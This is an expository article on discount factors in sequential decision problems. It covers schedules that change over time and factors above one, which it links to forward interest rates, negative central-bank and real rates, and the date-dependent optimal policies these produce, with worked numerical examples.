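# Time-varying discount rates in sequential decision problems, including discount factors above one

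## Rewards over time and the constant discount factor

A discount factor converts the value of a reward one step from now into its value today. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is due tomorrow and 8.1 if it is due the day after. Discount factors are used in valuing bonds and firms, in economic models of saving, in scheduling repairs, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. Textbook theory in these fields normally uses the same factor, less than one, for every step. But interest rates change from year to year and have sometimes been negative, and a negative rate makes the factor greater than one. How much of the textbook theory still holds in these cases depends on where it relies on a constant factor.

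### The decision model

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) describes as follows. A system has a finite number of states. Each day, a decision maker observes the current state s and chooses an action a from a finite list. The state and action determine the immediate reward r(s, a) and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the system will be in state s′ the next day. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

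Take a machine that is either good or worn.

| State | Action | Reward today | State tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good or worn, probability ½ each |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Good |

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and possibly for each date as well. It is stationary if it ignores the date. The machine's owner has only one real decision, so there are two stationary policies to compare: always repair a worn machine, or never repair it. (Randomising between them is also possible but gains nothing here.)

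The value of a policy π from state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards today, tomorrow and the day after. Let γ be 0.9. A worn machine that nobody repairs is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + …, which comes to 40. Under the repair policy a worn machine is worth 0.9 times a good one, and a good one is worth 10 + 0.9 × (½ good + ½ worn). Solving the two equations gives about 69.0 for a good machine and 62.1 for a worn one, so repairing wins easily.

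The calculation rests on a recursion: value today is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system lands tomorrow. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, adds the choice of action:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V(s) is now the best value that any policy can achieve. For the worn machine, running gives 4 + 0.9 × 62.1 = 59.9 and repairing gives 0.9 × 69.0 = 62.1, which agrees with the value found above. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, read the equation as reducing an infinite-horizon problem to one with two periods, the present and the future.

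The discount factor affects which policy is best, as well as the totals. In this example, repairing the machine is better if γ is above ½. Below ½, the 4 the owner gives up today outweighs the discounted value of the extra rewards from a good machine, so the best policy is to run the worn machine forever.

### Where the factor comes from

People discount for several reasons, and the reasons do not agree on whether a factor above one makes sense.

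One reason to discount future rewards is interest. If money earns a rate r per period, then 1/(1 + r) put aside today grows to 1 by the next period, so a payment of 1 next period is worth 1/(1 + r) now. Sargent and Stachurski value a firm's profits this way. At 4 percent, the discount factor γ = 1/(1 + r) is about 0.96, and 100 due in ten years is worth about 68 today. The factor falls as the rate rises. It is exactly one when the rate is zero and about 1.005 when the rate is −0.5 percent. The two are easy to confuse because many writers in reinforcement learning, including Chen and Allen (2025) in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, use "discount rate" for γ itself.

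Another reason for a discount factor below one is impatience. An unemployed worker who would rather have a wage now than the same wage next month discounts the later wage regardless of the interest rate. Economists usually write this factor as β, particularly when discounting utility from consumption rather than money.

The discount factor can also represent the probability that the process continues. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the example of a machine that earns 1 a day and, at the end of each day, breaks down permanently with probability p. Tomorrow's expected earnings are then 1 − p, the same as if the machine never broke and the owner discounted by 1 − p. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) models a two-player game that may stop after any move. The notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show that if M is the largest payoff and s the smallest stopping probability, the expected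 total gain is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

A discount factor below one is also convenient, because the sum of infinitely many rewards might otherwise be infinite. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter typically just picks γ to balance current and future rewards.

Whether a discount factor can exceed one depends on what it represents. If it comes from an interest rate, it exceeds one when the rate is negative. If it is a survival probability, it cannot exceed one. If it measures impatience, it is below one by definition, though a person can care more about later rewards than earlier ones. If it is used for convenience, to keep the sum of rewards finite, it can exceed one at some steps, and whether the sum stays finite then depends on the factors at the other steps.

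### What a constant factor below one provides

The convenience is considerable. Suppose no reward is larger than R in absolute value. The reward t steps ahead then contributes at most γ^t R, and the whole stream is worth at most

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

For the machine, R is 10 and γ is 0.9, so no policy from any state can be worth more than 100. The total weight of all dates is 1/(1 − γ), here 10, which works as a kind of effective horizon. It is 100 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1, where the bound no longer applies. Blackwell called the case γ = 1 "substantially more difficult" and approached it as a limit of factors below one.

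By the same bound, rewards from step T onward add at most γ^T R/(1 − γ) to today's value. In the machine example, rewards after the first fifty days add at most about half a unit.

A constant factor also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve. The right-hand side of the equation turns any guess at the values, one number per state, into a new guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. In any given state, the action that is best under the first guess earns the same immediate reward under the second, and only the term γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) differs. The probabilities sum to one, so that term differs by at most γd. Another action may do better under the second guess, so the second guess's updated value is at most γd below the first's. Swapping the guesses gives the same bound in the other direction. Each update therefore shrinks the largest gap by a factor of γ or better.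 A map that shrinks gaps by a constant factor below one is called a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction on a space like this one has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updates approach from any start.

Starting the machine from a guess of zero everywhere:

| Updates | Good | Worn | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 69.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 59.0 |
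| 2 | 16.3 | 9 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 46.2 | 39.3 | 22.7 |
| 40 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 0.96 |

After the first few rows, the error falls by almost exactly a tenth from one row to the next. With γ = 0.99, the same machine needs about 650 updates to get the error below 1, so discount factors close to one require many updates even when convergence is guaranteed.

The fixed point is unique among bounded value functions, but with infinitely many states, unbounded functions can also satisfy the Bellman equation. *Infinite horizon MDPs* gives an example, credited to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, in which the state is a non-negative number that grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step and the reward is always zero. The true value is zero, but the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = γV(s/γ), which any multiple of s satisfies. These false solutions grow as fast as discounting shrinks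 them, so their discounted value never approaches zero.

Finally, some stationary policy is optimal. Every morning the owner of the machine faces the same actions, rewards and probabilities, and puts the same weights on rewards one, two or three days ahead, so a rule that is best today is also best tomorrow. Formally, a policy that picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation does as well as any other policy, including those that randomise or remember the whole past. An optimal policy can therefore be written as a single table with one action for each state, instead of an infinite list with a separate rule for each date.

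### A last day changes things

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, values stay finite whatever the discount factors are, because a sum of finitely many bounded rewards is finite. For example, ten rewards of 1 with a discount factor of 1.1, which makes later rewards count for more, add up to about 15.9. Chen and Allen make this point by treating the end of the process as a discount factor of zero. Rewards after that don't count, so the earlier factors can be any non-negative numbers within the computer's numerical limits.

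Backward induction solves the last step first, then the one before it, and so on. The table above already gives the machine's values, because updating n times from zero gives exactly the best value with n days left. With one day left, a worn machine should run, since running yields 4 and repair yields 0. With two days left it should go in for repair, since 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. The finite horizon keeps the values finite, but the best policy is no longer stationary, so the owner needs to know the date. The method also works with a factor of 1.1. Repair is then worth 11 against 8.4 for running with two days left, and 19.5 against 16.1 with three. The values are still finite for any finite horizon, though they grow without limit as the horizon lengthens.

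### When the factor moves

When a process has no last day, letting the discount factor vary and letting it exceed one affect different results. Suppose the one-step factors form a known schedule γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, …, all below 0.95. The bound and the shrinking of errors still hold with 0.95 in place of γ, but the argument for a stationary policy fails because the owner may face a different problem tomorrow than today. Factors above one can make the sum infinite. If the factor is constant and above one, the good machine is worth an infinite amount under either policy, so comparing the two values is meaningless. But a single factor of 1.1 followed by 0.9 forever gives a total weight of 1 + 1.1 × 10 = 12, so values can be finite even when not every factor is below one.

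Economists came to the subject first. Paul Samuelson's 1937 note on measuring utility gave the discounted sum its modern form. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson needed choices over time only to measure utility. Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity" and thought it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who discounts by delay will keep to a plan only if the rate is constant. Government practice also varies: Webb, an economist at Manchester, contrasts the constant rates of US public institutions with the declining rates of various European ones. In dynamic programming, Hinderer (1970), in *Foundations of Non-stationary Dynamic Programming with Discrete Time Parameter*, developed the theory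 for problems that change with the date. Economic modellers have since let the factor differ between people, as Krusell and Smith did to match the concentration of wealth, or vary with the state of the economy, as Stachurski and Zhang did. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists both among the uses of variable factors in social science. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea mostly from the 2010s. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, trace related settings in that field through work by Sutton and colleagues in 2011, White in 2017, and both Pitis and Fedus and colleagues in 2019. White's version attached a factor to each transition between states. Chen and Allen then asked whether factors must stay fixed and whether they must stay at or below one, and built a framework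 that requires neither. Their reasons for doubting both came from finance, where bond prices already depend on a different rate for each maturity.

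## Spot rates, forward rates and negative interest

Government bond prices imply a schedule of discount factors, which traders usually quote as interest rates. Each one-step discount factor in a decision model corresponds to a one-period forward rate, which is negative when the factor is above one.

### Bond prices as discount factors

Let γ_t be the one-step factor that carries value from date t back to date t − 1. A stream of certain rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … then has the present value

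V₀ = r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃r₃ + …

The weight on the reward at date i is the cumulative factor Γ(0, i) = γ₁γ₂…γ_i. From a later date t, the weight is Γ(t, i), the product of the factors from t + 1 to i, with Γ(t, t) = 1. The value V_t is the weighted sum of the rewards from date t onward. It also follows from the recursion V_t = r_t + γ_(t+1)V_(t+1), which is the Bellman equation with a discount factor that depends on the date and no choice of action.

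A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment, here 1 at date i, and nothing before that. Its price today, P(i), is what buyers give up now for 1 at date i, so P(i) is the market's version of Γ(0, i). Traders express this price as a spot rate s_i, the constant yearly rate that would produce it:

P(i) = 1/(1 + s_i)^i.

A forward rate f_i covers one future period only, from date i − 1 to date i, on terms that the two sides agree today. Bond prices determine it:

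1 + f_i = P(i − 1)/P(i).

Replacing prices with cumulative factors makes the right-hand side Γ(0, i − 1)/Γ(0, i) = 1/γ_i, so γ_i = 1/(1 + f_i). The one-step factor γ_i therefore corresponds to the forward rate f_i and exceeds one exactly when f_i is negative.

Take yearly periods and forward rates of 2 percent, −0.5 percent and 1 percent.

| Date | Forward rate for the year ending then | One-step factor | Cumulative factor | Spot rate |
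|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.9804 | 0.9804 | 2.00% |
| 2 | −0.5% | 1.0050 | 0.9853 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.9901 | 0.9756 | 0.83% |

A payment of 100 is worth 98.04 today if it arrives at date 1 and 98.53 if it arrives at date 2. Money loses half a percent in the second year, so anyone who wants 100 at date 2 needs 100.50 at date 1.

The spot rates in the last column are all positive. One plus the spot rate is the geometric mean of one plus each forward rate up to that date, so a spot rate can be positive even when one year's forward rate is negative. With a one-year rate of 2 percent, the second year's forward rate turns negative once the two-year spot rate falls below about 1 percent. Negative forward rates are easier to see in bond prices, because a discount factor above one makes a longer bond cost more than a shorter one.

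An investor can lock in the third year's forward rate by trading bonds, without a special contract. The investor buys one three-year bond for 0.9756 and sells 0.9901 two-year bonds at 0.9853 each, which brings in 0.9756, so the net cost today is zero. At date 2 the investor pays 0.9901, and at date 3 receives 1, which amounts to lending at 1 percent for the third year.

The recursion values an ordinary bond in the same way. A bond that pays 5, 5 and 105 at dates 1, 2 and 3 is worth 5 + 0.9901 × 105 = 108.96 at date 2, counting the payment due that day. At date 1 it is worth 5 + 1.0050 × 108.96 = 114.51, and today it is worth 0.9804 × 114.51 = 112.26. Multiplying each payment by its price in the table and adding the results gives the same value.

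### Why spot rates do not fit

Chen and Allen equate the spot rates used in bond pricing with time-dependent discount factors. This works if each date i has its own factor 1/(1 + s_i), raised to the power i, but not in the framework they then build, which weights each reward by a product of one-step factors.

Mistakenly using the spot rates above as one-step rates gives discount factors of 0.9804, 0.9926 and 0.9918. Their product values a payment of 100 at date 3 at 96.52, against a true price of 97.56. The product of the first two values the same payment at date 2 at 97.32, against 98.53. These values are too low because the first year's 2 percent is part of all three spot rates, so the product counts it repeatedly. The factor above one is also lost, so a payment at date 2 is no longer worth more than an equal payment at date 1.

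A recursion also needs a discount factor for each step that stays the same whatever date it is viewed from. Forward rates on a known schedule have this property. The rate for the third year is 1 percent as seen from date 0, date 1 or date 2. The spot rate for a payment at date 3 is 0.83 percent at date 0 but 0.25 percent at date 1, when only the years at −0.5 and 1 percent remain. A model that used spot rates would have to replace all of them at every step.

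The match is exact only if the schedule is known. In a real market, next year's one-year rate will usually differ from the forward rate quoted today, so the one-step factor is random and needs separate treatment. Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discounting the Distant Future* that the formula still holds in an averaged form. The discount function for random rates, the expected value of exp(−∫r dt), is formally identical to the price of a zero-coupon bond.

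### Central banks below zero

Central banks introduced negative rates by charging commercial banks for the money they keep at the central bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a deposit facility where banks can leave money overnight at a rate it sets in advance. According to Tradeweb's *Japan Government Bond Update* (2016), the ECB was the first major central bank to adopt a negative rate, in 2014. Its deposit rate was still −0.50 percent on 20 July 2022 and rose to zero a week later (FRED, *ECB Deposit Facility Rate for Euro Area (ECBDFR)*).

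Japan followed on 16 February 2016, after a 5–4 vote on 29 January. The Bank of Japan's *Key Points of Today's Policy Decisions* (2016) divided each institution's balance into three tiers, a method it credited to European central banks, particularly Switzerland's. The "basic balance" earned 0.1 percent, the "macro add-on balance" earned nothing, and the remainder, the "policy-rate balance", was charged 0.1 percent. The Bank ended this system on 19 March 2024 and set a target of 0 to 0.1 percent for the overnight rate at which banks lend to one another, as Governor Ueda describes in *On the recent changes in the Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy Framework* (2024). That rate had been between −0.1 and 0 percent, according to the Bank's *Changes in the Monetary Policy Framework (March 2024)* (2024). Bloomberg's *BOJ Ends Era of Negative Rates With Few Clues on More Hikes* (2024) described Japan's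 negative rate as the last in the world.

Chen and Allen suggest that Japan's policy amounts to a factor above one for an agent representing all the country's bank accounts, but the average factor for the accounts that banks held at the Bank of Japan was slightly below one. A chart by Daiwa Institute of Research (2023) puts about 206 trillion yen in the +0.1 percent tier, 275 trillion in the zero tier and 26 trillion in the −0.1 percent tier. Banks therefore earned 206 billion yen a year and paid 26 billion, a net return of about 0.04 percent on their balances. However, a bank was likely to pay 0.1 percent on any yen it added. A bank deciding what to do with one more yen should use the rate on that yen, so a factor of 1.001 was right for that decision, though it did not describe the whole account.

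The rate could also depend on whether a bank was lending or borrowing. The ECB decision that ended the negative rate, reprinted in RE+D magazine's *ECB raises interest rates by 50bps* (2022), raised three rates by half a percentage point each. Until then, a bank paid 0.5 percent to leave money with the ECB overnight but nothing to borrow from it for a week. Its discount factor was therefore 1.005 for money it held and 1 for money it owed.

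Switzerland charged 0.75 percent on large deposits for most of the years from 2015 to 2022, and it now charges less. According to the Swiss National Bank's *Monetary policy assessment of 24 September 2026* (2026), the policy rate stayed at 0 percent, and deposits above a threshold earn 0.25 points less. The bank's page *Current interest rates and exchange rates* lists both rates as effective from 20 June 2025. It also lists an overnight market rate of −0.04 percent on 10 November 2026 and a ten-year spot rate of 0.529 percent a day later. These market rates imply a discount factor just above one overnight and a cumulative factor of about 0.95 over ten years.

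No policy rate is now below zero. The Swiss rate, at zero, was the lowest in the world in September 2026 (Le News, *Swiss central bank maintains world’s lowest rate*, 2026). The ECB held its rate at 2.5 percent on 29 October (Euronews, *ECB holds rates at 2.5%*, 2026). Japan's central bank kept its rate at about 1.25 percent the next day, the 31-year high it had reached in September (Xinhua, *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved*, 2026). Its next meeting is on 17 and 18 December, and markets increasingly expect another rise.

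### Real rates have been negative far more often

These rates are nominal. A real rate adjusts for inflation, so it compares the goods that money buys now and later. If prices rise by 2 percent while money earns 1.25 percent, 100 lent today buys about 0.7 percent less next year, and the real discount factor is 1.02/1.0125, or about 1.007. Those are roughly Japan's figures in late 2026, since the Bank of Japan puts underlying inflation at about its 2 percent target. *Real Interest Rates "Very Low" despite Rate Hike* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported that the bank's governor had already described real rates as negative a year earlier, when the policy rate was 0.75 percent. The Swiss real rate is also negative, with inflation at 0.8 percent in August 2026.

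The right discount factor depends on the unit of the rewards. A firm whose rewards are in yen should discount at nominal rates, and a household planning how much to eat should discount at real rates. In Japan today, the one-year discount factor is below one for the firm and above one for the household.

Farmer and colleagues measured how often real rates were negative, using records for Britain from 1900 and the United States from about 1920, for both three-month bills and ten-year bonds. They calculated the real rate as the nominal yield minus the inflation that followed, averaged over the next ten years for the bonds. Perelló, Montero and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical analysis and stochastic interest rate modeling for valuing the future*, had done the same for long-term rates over longer periods, starting in 1694 for Britain and 1820 for the United States. The table gives the share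 of the time that real rates were below zero.

| | Three-month rate | Ten-year rate | Long-term rate, longer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 32% | 38% | 14% |
| United States | 32% | 30% | 19% |

Britain's three-month real rate came close to −10 percent or fell below it in four episodes, and the American rate fell below −10 percent during the Second World War. A real rate of −10 percent means a one-year discount factor of about 1.1, far above any that nominal rates have implied.

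The estimate that rates are negative "about a third of the time" fits the twentieth century better than longer periods. In Britain, rates were negative 14 percent of the time, or about 45 years out of more than three hundred, and the higher share in the shorter record implies that most of those years fell after 1900. Across the 14 countries in Perelló and colleagues' sample, the average was 26 percent, ranging from 14 percent in Britain and Germany to 56 percent in Chile.

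Farmer and colleagues subtract the inflation that followed, which assumes, as they acknowledge, that people forecast it correctly. This weakness matters for decision models because someone who lent at 4 percent before an unexpected burst of 15 percent inflation lost a great deal but did not plan on a discount factor above one. The records show how often lenders lost purchasing power, but not how often they expected to, which was probably less.

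### A price is not a weight

Someone who can borrow and lend at the rates in the three-year example can exchange 100 at date 2 for 98.53 today, or the reverse. They should choose the income stream with the highest present value at those rates, however impatient they are, because they can trade it for any pattern of payments that another stream could provide and have money left over.

The discount factor in an objective gives no such opportunity, because nobody offers to trade a reward today for one tomorrow. If the planner of a repair schedule sets the factor to 1.005, a reward tomorrow counts for slightly more than the same reward today. The planner could set it to 1.5 and nobody could make money from that choice. Whether 1.5 is sensible depends on what the planner wants.

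Market rates cannot stay nearly that low, because people can hold cash instead of lending it, and 1 in banknotes is still 1 a year later. Suppose the one-year rate were −5 percent and storing cash cost nothing. Anyone able to borrow at that rate could borrow 1.053 today, store 1 to repay the loan next year, and keep the remaining 0.053. Everyone would want to borrow and nobody would lend, so the rate would rise until the trade was no longer profitable. In practice, storing, insuring and moving large sums costs money, so rates can fall somewhat below zero. If holding cash for a year costs a fraction c of its value, the one-year rate cannot stay much below −c, and the discount factor cannot stay much above 1/(1 − c). The policy rates described above are consistent with this, since none went below −0.75 percent.

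Real rates have no such floor, because inflation also reduces the purchasing power of banknotes. With inflation at 10 percent, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of about −9 percent, and banknotes kept in a safe earn the same real return. This is why the British and American real rates could fall so far when nominal rates did not.

The prices of long-lived assets also limit how long buyers can expect negative rates to last. A bond that pays 1 a year for ever costs 1/r at a constant positive rate r, which is 25 at 4 percent and 1,000 at 0.1 percent. At a constant rate of −0.5 percent, each payment is worth more today than the one before it. The first ten are worth 10.3, the first hundred 130 and the first thousand about 29,900, and the total has no limit. Farmland yields a rent every year for ever, so it too would have an infinite price. Since land sells at finite prices, buyers cannot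 believe that negative rates will last for ever. The price stays finite if negative rates eventually end, even after a long spell. Ten years at −0.5 percent followed by 2 percent for ever puts the price of the bond at about 63, compared with 50 at 2 percent throughout. The total in a decision problem's objective is not a market price, so land prices do not rule out an infinite one. The conditions that keep it finite on a known schedule of rates need a separate section.

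Market rates also include a charge for risk that a planner may not want to copy. In the data of Farmer and colleagues, the ten-year real rate averaged 1.63 percent in Britain and 2 percent in the United States, against just under 1 percent for three-month bills in both countries. They attribute the gap to the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, and estimate that return separately from the average short rate. A forward rate taken from long bonds is therefore a poor forecast of the future short rate. It is still the right rate for discounting a certain payment, because one can trade at it. If rewards are uncertain, multiplying the average reward by a bond price leaves out whatever the market would charge for their risk.

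### Control models that borrow a short-rate model

Some control theorists have taken their discount factors directly from finance models of the short rate, the interest rate over the next brief period. García and González-Hernández (2016), in *Discrete-time Markov control processes with recursive discount rates*, have in mind a small investor or business owner who cannot influence interest rates. A central bank or a monopoly would need a different model, in which its own actions change the rate.

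Their controller minimises the expected total of costs c(x_n, a_n), where x_n is the state and a_n the action at date n. Each cost carries the weight exp(−(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(n−1))). The one-step factor is thus e^(−r), which at 2 percent is 0.9802, close to the 0.9804 that yearly compounding gives. Each rate follows from the last by a known rule, r_n = R_n(r_(n−1)). The Bellman equation then reads

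J_n(x, r_n) = min over a of { c(x, a) + e^(−r_n) E[J_(n+1)(x′, r_(n+1))] },

where x′ is the random next state. The current rate sits beside the state, and the next rate is already determined.

For the rule itself they turn to the Vasicek model, in which the rate drifts towards a normal level θ at speed κ while random shocks push it about. They take the expected rate one period ahead,

r_n = e^(−κ)r_(n−1) + (1 − e^(−κ))θ,

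which is a weighted average of the last rate and the normal one. They also let θ and κ differ from period to period. The shocks average out, so what remains is a schedule that the starting rate fixes in full. This has a cost. The average of e^(−r) over random rates exceeds e^(−r) at the average rate, so the schedule undervalues distant payments compared with a bond priced by the full Vasicek model.

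García and González-Hernández require every rate to be positive, which keeps every discount factor below one. The Vasicek equation allows negative rates, which most standard bond-pricing models rule out. Farmer and colleagues chose it for that reason, calling it by the name physicists use, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck. For British real rates they estimate a normal level of 0.84 percent and a speed of 0.82 a year. With those two numbers, the recursion gives the following schedules from starting rates of 5 percent and −5 percent.

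| Year | Rate from 5% | One-step factor | Rate from −5% | One-step factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 0.951 | −5.00% | 1.051 |
| 1 | 2.67% | 0.974 | −1.73% | 1.017 |
| 2 | 1.65% | 0.984 | −0.29% | 1.003 |
| 3 | 1.20% | 0.988 | 0.34% | 0.997 |

Both schedules approach a discount factor of 0.992. The one that starts at −5 percent has three factors above one, and under it a unit of goods four years ahead is worth about 1.07 units now.

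For a finite horizon, García and González-Hernández show that backward induction works as it does with a constant factor. For an infinite horizon, they prove under mild conditions that some policy without randomisation is optimal, though its rule may differ from date to date. In one of their two examples, the cost of controlling a system grows with the square of the state and of the control. The optimal control at each date is proportional to the state, and the proportion depends on future rates.

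In the other example, the best policy depends on the sign of the rate. Each period a consumer spends part of their capital and keeps the rest, which carries over unchanged to the next period, when some random income is added. Each unit spent earns a reward of b, so a unit kept and spent next period is worth b·e^(−r) today. With positive rates e^(−r) is below one, so the best policy is to spend everything at every date. On the schedule that starts at −5 percent, a unit kept until date 3 is worth about 1.07 units spent now, and waiting any longer loses value. The best policy is then to spend nothing for three years, then everything, and after that each year's income as it arrives.

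## How a schedule of factors changes the best policy

The consumer who spends nothing for three years and everything afterwards follows a rule that depends on the date, even though only the discount factor changes from year to year. The same can happen in any decision problem with a known schedule of discount factors, so the Bellman equation must include the date.

### One equation for each date

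Let V_t(s) be the best value that any policy can achieve from state s at date t, in units of date t. If the rewards and transition probabilities never change, then

V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ_(t+1) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_(t+1)(s′) }.

With a constant factor, the same function V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, and the solution is a fixed point. With a schedule of factors, V_t depends on V_(t+1), which depends on V_(t+2), and so on, so the solution is a sequence of functions. Chen and Allen prove that a policy is optimal if and only if its values satisfy these equations. They assume that the total weight of future rewards stays bounded and that the products of successive factors shrink to zero, which allows some factors above one.

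Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon*, prove a version for non-negative costs and discount factors of at most one. As in the example credited to Bertsekas, the equations can have more than one solution, and the true values are the smallest non-negative one.

When discount factors vary over time, the best action can depend on the date as well as the state. Suppose the owner of the machine from the first section has a discount factor of 0.5 for the first step and 0.9 for every later step. From tomorrow the problem is the one already solved, so a good machine will be worth 69.0 and a worn one 62.1. Today, running a worn machine is worth 4 + 0.5 × 62.1 = 35.0, and repairing it is worth 0.5 × 69.0 = 34.5. The owner should run it today and repair it tomorrow, even though it will be worn on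 both days, with the same options.

Repairing the machine today is worthwhile only if the first factor is above 0.58. The threshold differs from the ½ found with a constant factor because the choice also depends on tomorrow's values, which depend on every later factor. If the factors alternate between 0.5 and 0.9 forever, the best policy alternates as well. A worn machine is then worth 13.5 when the current factor is 0.5, compared with 12.5 if the owner repairs it whenever it is worn and 10.9 if the owner never does.

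*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives a simpler case, taken from Fedus and colleagues. Someone can have $1 at date t or $1.10 at date t + 1. Waiting is better if the factor between the two dates is above 1/1.1, or 10/11. Under a constant factor, the best choice is the same at every date. But if a reward at date t has the weight 1/(1 + t), the one-step factor starts at 1/2 and rises towards one. It reaches 10/11 between dates 9 and 10, so the person should take the dollar before date 9 and wait after it. Because these weights are attached to calendar dates, the person can make this plan at the start and keep to it. Weights that depend on how far away a reward is can make people revise their plans, as the next section explains.

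When the discount factor varies over time, the policy has to depend on the date as well as the state, but on nothing else. Randomising between two actions gives an average of their values, which cannot exceed the better one. Remembering the past does not help either, because the state and the date already determine what can happen next and how much it counts. Chen and Allen prove that there is an optimal policy that picks a single action for each state and date.

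Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, reaches the same result by making the date part of the state. A worn machine on Monday and a worn machine on Tuesday become different states, and each occurs at most once. The enlarged problem can use a constant factor below one, with the irregular part of the discounting moved into the rewards. The ordinary theory then gives an optimal stationary policy, which specifies one action for each state and date in the original problem. The method works if the weight on date t never exceeds Kβ^t for some constant K and some β below one, so the schedule can include a few factors above one.

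### When the schedule settles down

If the factors equal 0.9 from some date N onward, the owner of the machine faces the same problem every day from then on, so a stationary policy is enough from that date. Chen and Allen prove a slightly stronger result for the case where rewards, transitions and factors are all constant and the factors are below one. In that case, the rule that an optimal policy uses on any single date is also optimal when used on every date.

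If the discount factor is constant from date N on, a problem with an infinite schedule splits into two finite tasks. The owner first solves the constant problem, which gives the values at date N, and then works backward from date N − 1 to today. The resulting policy has N rules for the dates before N and one rule from date N on. Carmon calls such a policy N-stationary.

When the discount factors approach a constant without reaching it, the best policy may never stop changing. At a constant factor of ½, the machine's owner is indifferent between running a worn machine and repairing it. Suppose instead that the factors are ½ + 0.1/t at even dates and ½ − 0.1/t at odd dates. The deviations from ½ shrink to zero, but their sign keeps changing and the best action changes with it, so there is no date after which a single rule is optimal. Carmon also constructs a problem with steadily falling weights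 and no optimal N-stationary policy. Such cases require a tie between actions in some state at the limiting factor. If one action is strictly best in each state at that factor, the values eventually come close enough to their limits for that action to stay best.

One family of schedules always has an optimal N-stationary policy when there are finitely many states and actions. In this family, the decision maker receives several streams of reward, each with its own constant factor, like a manager of projects that run on different time scales. Carmon reviews Feinberg and Shwartz's work on this case. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.99, the weight of the 0.9 stream relative to the 0.99 stream falls by a factor of more than 100 in fifty steps. Eventually even the smallest mistake about the 0.99 stream loses more than the 0.9 stream could make up, and from then on the manager uses the 0.9 stream only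 to break ties.

For weights such as 1/(1 + t), the one-step discount factors rise towards one instead of settling at a constant below it. Moghimi and colleagues use an approximation in which the agent follows the true schedule up to a planning horizon, then switches to a stationary policy for a constant factor. They prove a bound on the resulting loss. They exclude factors above one on the principle that people do not value future rewards more than present ones.

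### When to sell

Suppose someone owns an asset that they can sell once, at any date. Its price is 100 today and rises by 3 percent a step. The discount factors are 0.98, 0.96 and 1.01 for the first three steps, then 0.95 forever.

| Date | Factor for the step ending then | Price | Present value if sold | Change from one date earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.98 | 103 | 100.94 | +0.94 |
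| 2 | 0.96 | 106.09 | 99.81 | −1.13 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 109.27 | 103.83 | +4.02 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 112.55 | 101.60 | −2.23 |

Backward induction can start at date 3, because the discount factor is constant from then on. Each further step of waiting multiplies the present value by 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.9785, so an owner who still holds the asset at date 3 should sell it for 109.27. At date 2 the owner can sell for 106.09 or wait, which is better because it is worth 1.01 × 109.27 = 110.37. At date 1 selling brings 103 and waiting is worth 0.96 × 110.37 = 105.95. At date 0 selling brings 100 and waiting is worth 0.98 × 105.95 = 103.83. The owner should therefore wait until date 3 and then sell.

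An owner who looked only one step ahead would sell too early. At date 1, selling yields 103, while waiting one step and then selling yields 0.96 × 106.09 = 101.85, so the owner would sell and give up 2.95, almost 3 percent of the price.

The lecture notes *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* call this the one-stage look-ahead rule, or the myopic rule. Its only possible error is selling too early. If selling tomorrow beats selling today, waiting is right, because the owner can do at least that well by waiting. But if selling today beats selling tomorrow, some later date may still beat both. In the notes' example, the payoffs are 1, 0, 2 and then 0 forever, so the myopic rule takes the 1 and misses the 2.

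The notes also give a condition that makes the myopic rule reliable. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage whatever happens. In a monotone problem, the myopic rule is optimal for any finite horizon, and for an infinite one if long finite problems approximate it well. The selling problem is not monotone because the comparison favours selling at date 1, waiting at date 2 and selling from date 3 on. Replacing the factor of 1.01 with 0.97 makes it monotone. The present value at date 3 then drops to 99.72, and the best time to sell becomes date 1, when the myopic owner sells.

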